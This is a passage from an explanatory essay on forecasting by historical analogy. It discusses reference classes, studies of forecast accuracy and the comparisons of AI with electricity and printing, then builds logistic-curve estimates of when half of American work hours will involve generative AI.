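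People may also choose a case because it supports what they already believe. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, suspect that people who forecast without a method stop looking once they find one supporting analogy. In their example, US Environmental Protection Agency officials approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, after comparing the site only with Milford Haven, a British oil port. Two researchers objected that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near the port and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

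Forecasters have drawn opposite conclusions from the same comparison to electricity. Ng predicts change within several years, while Narayanan and Kapoor predict it will take decades.

Hindsight makes the past look more predictable than it was. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. The list included the widespread use of computers in business, which now seems obvious, but also human hibernation for months or years and nuclear explosives for digging. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reports that a later panel of eight experts judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of them, although their wording leaves some doubt about how confident they were. People looking for a precedent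 for AI today compare it with computers and lasers, never with hibernation, so they consider only the technologies that succeeded.

### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster uses to find a base rate, which is how often something happened in those cases. Green and Armstrong retell a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who worked with a small team on a school curriculum in Israel. The members predicted they would need 18 to 30 months to prepare a proposal. Kahneman then asked the most experienced member how similar teams had done. About 40% had given up, and none of the others had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight. The experienced member knew about the other teams when he made his own prediction, but he did not take their results into account.

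The base rate was useful because there had been many similar projects and it was fairly clear which ones to count. Neither is true of general-purpose technologies. Suppose a forecaster wants to know how likely a new one is to bring a delayed productivity surge. A simple formula for someone with no other information is Laplace's rule of succession. If $k$ out of $n$ past cases had a surge, the probability for the next case is

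$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

The answer depends on which technologies we include in the class, even when nothing about AI changes. If the class contains only electricity and computers, and we count both American surges, the answer is 3/4, or 75%. Steam probably spread too gradually to cause a surge, so adding it lowers the answer to 3/5, or 60%. Bekar and colleagues found no clear slowdown and surge from railways or the iron steamship, and adding those two lowers it to 3/7, or 43%.

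A larger reference class provides more evidence, but its members may resemble AI less, and there is no formula for deciding how large the class should be. The best response is to show the forecast for several reasonable classes.

### Do better methods produce better forecasts?

Green and Armstrong (2007) tested whether experts forecast better when they have to use analogies systematically. They described eight real conflicts, disguised so that experts would not recognise them, and offered three to six possible outcomes for each. The conflicts included nurses threatening to strike for higher pay and two countries that had moved troops to their border in a dispute over a dam.

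Some experts chose the outcome they thought most likely. Others listed as many similar conflicts as they could, rated how similar each was from 0 to 10, and matched each outcome to one of the options. The researchers then used the outcome of the most similar conflict as the forecast, even if the expert expected something else.

| Basis of the forecast | Correct |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
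| Structured analogies, all forecasts | 46% |
| Structured analogies, expert listed only one | 38% |
| Structured analogies, expert listed two or more | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest one | 60% |

Expertise alone made little difference. In a related study, undergraduates were right 29% of the time, according to INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*. Experts also made poor use of their own analogies. In 22 cases, an expert's prediction contradicted the analogies they had listed. Those predictions were correct 25% of the time, while the researchers' rule would have been correct 45%.

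Listing several analogies may not have caused the higher accuracy, since people who can think of three similar disputes probably know more about disputes. When the researchers combined all the analogies instead of using each expert's closest one, accuracy fell to about 40%. The results therefore support searching widely and then judging similarity carefully, but not averaging every case that comes to mind.

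The experiment covered only eight conflicts, and the researchers did not assign experts to the two methods at random. Unaided experts did better on the nurses' dispute, with 73% correct compared with 57% for those using analogies. The method may also work less well for AI, because many of the experts had personal experience of similar disputes, while no one alive today ran a factory around 1900, when electric power was new.

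*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) studied forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, which is closer to what people attempt with AI. The forecasts came from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000, and Mullins could check 435 of these forecasts. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so a twenty-year forecast could be up to six years early or late and still succeed.

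| Method | Successful forecasts |
|---|---|
| Extending trends in numerical data | 48% |
| Judging trends without numerical data | 41% |
| Models | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 30% |
| Random guess, as Mullins estimated it | 21% |
| Asking experts | 16% |

Mullins concludes that every method beat a random guess, but the statistical test only checked whether any method was significantly *worse* than guessing. Asking experts was not significantly worse, but this doesn't show that it was better. Nearly all the expert forecasts also came from one 1964 RAND report, so their low score may reflect that report more than expert forecasting in general.

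Mullins did not test analogies as a separate method, but the results suggest using numerical trends where they exist, as they do for the spread of AI. Economic forecasts succeeded least often, at 18%, compared with 37% for technology. None of the study's six subject areas was religion, law or education, so the study provides little evidence about how well anyone can forecast the changes associated with printing.

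### Asking which consequences could happen again

Google researchers Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) argue in *AI is (not) the new* that people who call AI a new printing press rarely say whether they mean the scale of copying, the challenge to authority or the speed of change. To make analogies more precise, the researchers propose asking three questions about any technology: which human activity it changes (its "site"), by what logic it organises that activity, and through what technical mechanism it does so.

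A technology can have different effects depending on where it is used. The telegraph encouraged short factual reports in newspapers, while in commodity markets it reorganised trading and led to modern financial speculation.

The paper's main example is the search for information. A library catalogue and a search engine use different mechanisms but the same logic, since both direct the reader to a source with an address and an author. A language model instead infers a probable answer from patterns in its training text, and the reader may never see a source. Someone who compares a chatbot with a catalogue because both help people find things would miss this difference.

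Qadri and colleagues distinguish between a technology's structural consequences, which follow from its mechanism, and its contingent ones, which depend on institutions and human choices. They consider the press's ability to make thousands of identical copies structural and the division of the Catholic Church contingent, because the division also required translations into everyday languages and princes who protected reformers. China's long history of printing without a Reformation supports their view that the division was contingent. Their structural example is weaker because, as Johns found, copies of the same edition often differed.

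Qadri and colleagues consider the loss of provenance, the link between a claim and its source, to be structural in language models. They think that letting a model search for documents before it answers only reduces the problem, because the reader still sees the model's rewording. But a reader can open a document if the answer links to it, so design must affect how much provenance survives. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that people can dispute which features are structural and which are design choices. For example, AI's opacity might be unavoidable, or it might result from decisions not to publish training data or study how models work.

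Separating structural from contingent consequences helps with forecasting because we can sometimes predict the structural ones without any analogy. An engineer in the 1890s could see that a factory with a motor on each machine would not need line shafts. But nobody could have worked out from the motor alone when productivity would surge, because that also depended on wages, power prices and new buildings. The 40 years between electric power and the surge, and the 67 years between the press and Luther's theses, were both delays before contingent consequences, so they are among the parts of the two histories least likely to repeat.

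### When will half of American work hours involve AI?

Even a narrow question, such as when Americans will use generative AI in half of their work hours, can have very different answers. Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey asks workers how many days they used it and roughly how long each day, with choices such as "1 to 4 hours". According to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, these answers give a lower and an upper limit, and the published share is the midpoint.

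In November 2024 the limits were 1.6% and 6.6%, so the midpoint was 4.1%. The Forecasting Research Institute showed its expert panel a figure of 2%, which came from an earlier version of the research. Murphy and colleagues later adopted 4.1% as the baseline.

On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the date when the share reaches half is

$$t_{\text{half}} = t_0+\frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{1-s}{s}$$

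Here $s$ is the share at the starting date $t_0$, and $r$ is the growth rate. If AI spreads through work hours as fast as electric motors spread through factory power, $r$ is 0.147 a year. Starting from 4.1% in November 2024, the share would reach half in $3.15/0.147$, or about 21 years, which is 2046.

The expert panel's forecast implies faster growth. The median expert expected 18% of work hours to involve AI in 2030. If we place that figure in the middle of the year, the growth rate is

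$$r=\frac{\ln(0.959/0.041)-\ln(0.82/0.18)}{5.6\text{ years}}\approx 0.29\text{ a year}$$

and the share reaches half in 2035. Placing the 18% at the end of 2030 moves the date to 2036. The next table shows how the starting share affects both forecasts.

| Share in November 2024 | Half of hours at electricity's rate | Half of hours on a curve through 18% in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 2052 | 2033 |
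| 2% | 2051 | 2034 |
| 4.1% | 2046 | 2035 |
| 6.6% | 2042 | 2038 |

A lower starting share makes the electricity-based forecast later, because the share has further to rise at electricity's fixed rate, but it makes the panel-based forecast earlier. The panel's curve has to reach 18% in 2030 wherever it starts, so starting lower means faster growth, which the formula extends into the 2030s. The panelists might also have given a higher forecast if they had seen the 4.1% figure.

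Murphy and colleagues also report a more cautious forecast, in which the median expert gave a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9% in 2030. Growth from 4.1% at electricity's rate would bring the share to almost exactly 9%. The median expert therefore gave about a 25% chance that the share would grow more slowly than electricity's did, though panelists who had seen the 2% figure would not have thought of 9% as slow growth.

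Newer data do not settle which curve is better. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* puts the share at 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. This implies a growth rate of about 0.30 a year since late 2024, at which the share would reach half of hours in 2035. But the August survey put the share at 5.3%, which lowers the growth rate to 0.15 and delays the forecast by ten years, to 2045.

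The share of work hours at which AI use will level off is also uncertain. Bick and colleagues found no task in which more than 70% of workers use AI, and those who do may use it only part of the time. If use levels off at 60% of work hours, growth at electricity's rate would bring it to half of all hours in 2053 instead of 2046. If it levels off below 50%, it will never reach half.

### Deciding when to start counting

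Forecasts based on printing usually count from the date of an invention, but people disagree about when AI was invented. Luther published his theses 67 years after Gutenberg's press was running. The same delay would put AI's equivalent event in 2023 if we count from the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop that introduced the name "artificial intelligence", or in 2089 if we count from ChatGPT's release in 2022.

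The end date is just as flexible. The Peace of Augsburg came 105 years after the press, which gives 2061 or 2127 for AI, depending on the start date. The same comparison can support almost any date in the next hundred years, as well as one that has already passed. It is easy to find a start date that fits once we know what happened, so the loud arguments about AI and truth in 2023 give us little reason to prefer 1956.

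A better approach is to choose a rule for dating a technology's start, then apply it to both technologies. Jovanovic and Rousseau did this with their 1% rule for electricity and computers. For the comparison with printing, the rule might be the first product that customers could buy. Gutenberg was producing books for sale in the 1450s, but the researchers at Dartmouth had no product, so this rule suggests a start for AI much closer to 2022. It makes the comparison more consistent, but it gives no reason to expect another delay of 67 years.

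### A procedure for using analogies

The steps below reduce these problems, with the forecast for work hours as an example.

1. Name the property that the two cases share, and explain how it produced the effect in the first one. Here, the shared property is that organisations have to change equipment and routines before they can give more work to a new technology.
2. Use several cases, and choose them before calculating an answer. The rate of 0.147 comes from one technology in one country. Computers and the internet would be good additions if researchers could measure them in hours of use, and the set should include technologies that spread less than people expected.
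3. List the differences and say how each would change the forecast. AI needs less new equipment than electric motors did, which suggests an earlier date, while licensing rules suggest a later one. The measurements also differ. Factory statistics counted the power that motors supplied, but the AI survey counts people's time. An AI agent that works all night without supervision adds nothing to the share, so AI could do much more work without the share rising.
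4. Give a range that reflects the uncertain choices. For work hours, a reasonable range is 2033 to 2053, with some chance that the share never reaches half.
5. Decide in advance what evidence would change the forecast. Averaged over the four surveys of 2027, the share should be about 6% if AI follows electricity's curve and a little over 8% if it follows the panel's. An average is safer than a single result, because the share fell by a full percentage point between two surveys in 2026. If the average is still close to 5%, the forecaster should take a low ceiling more seriously.
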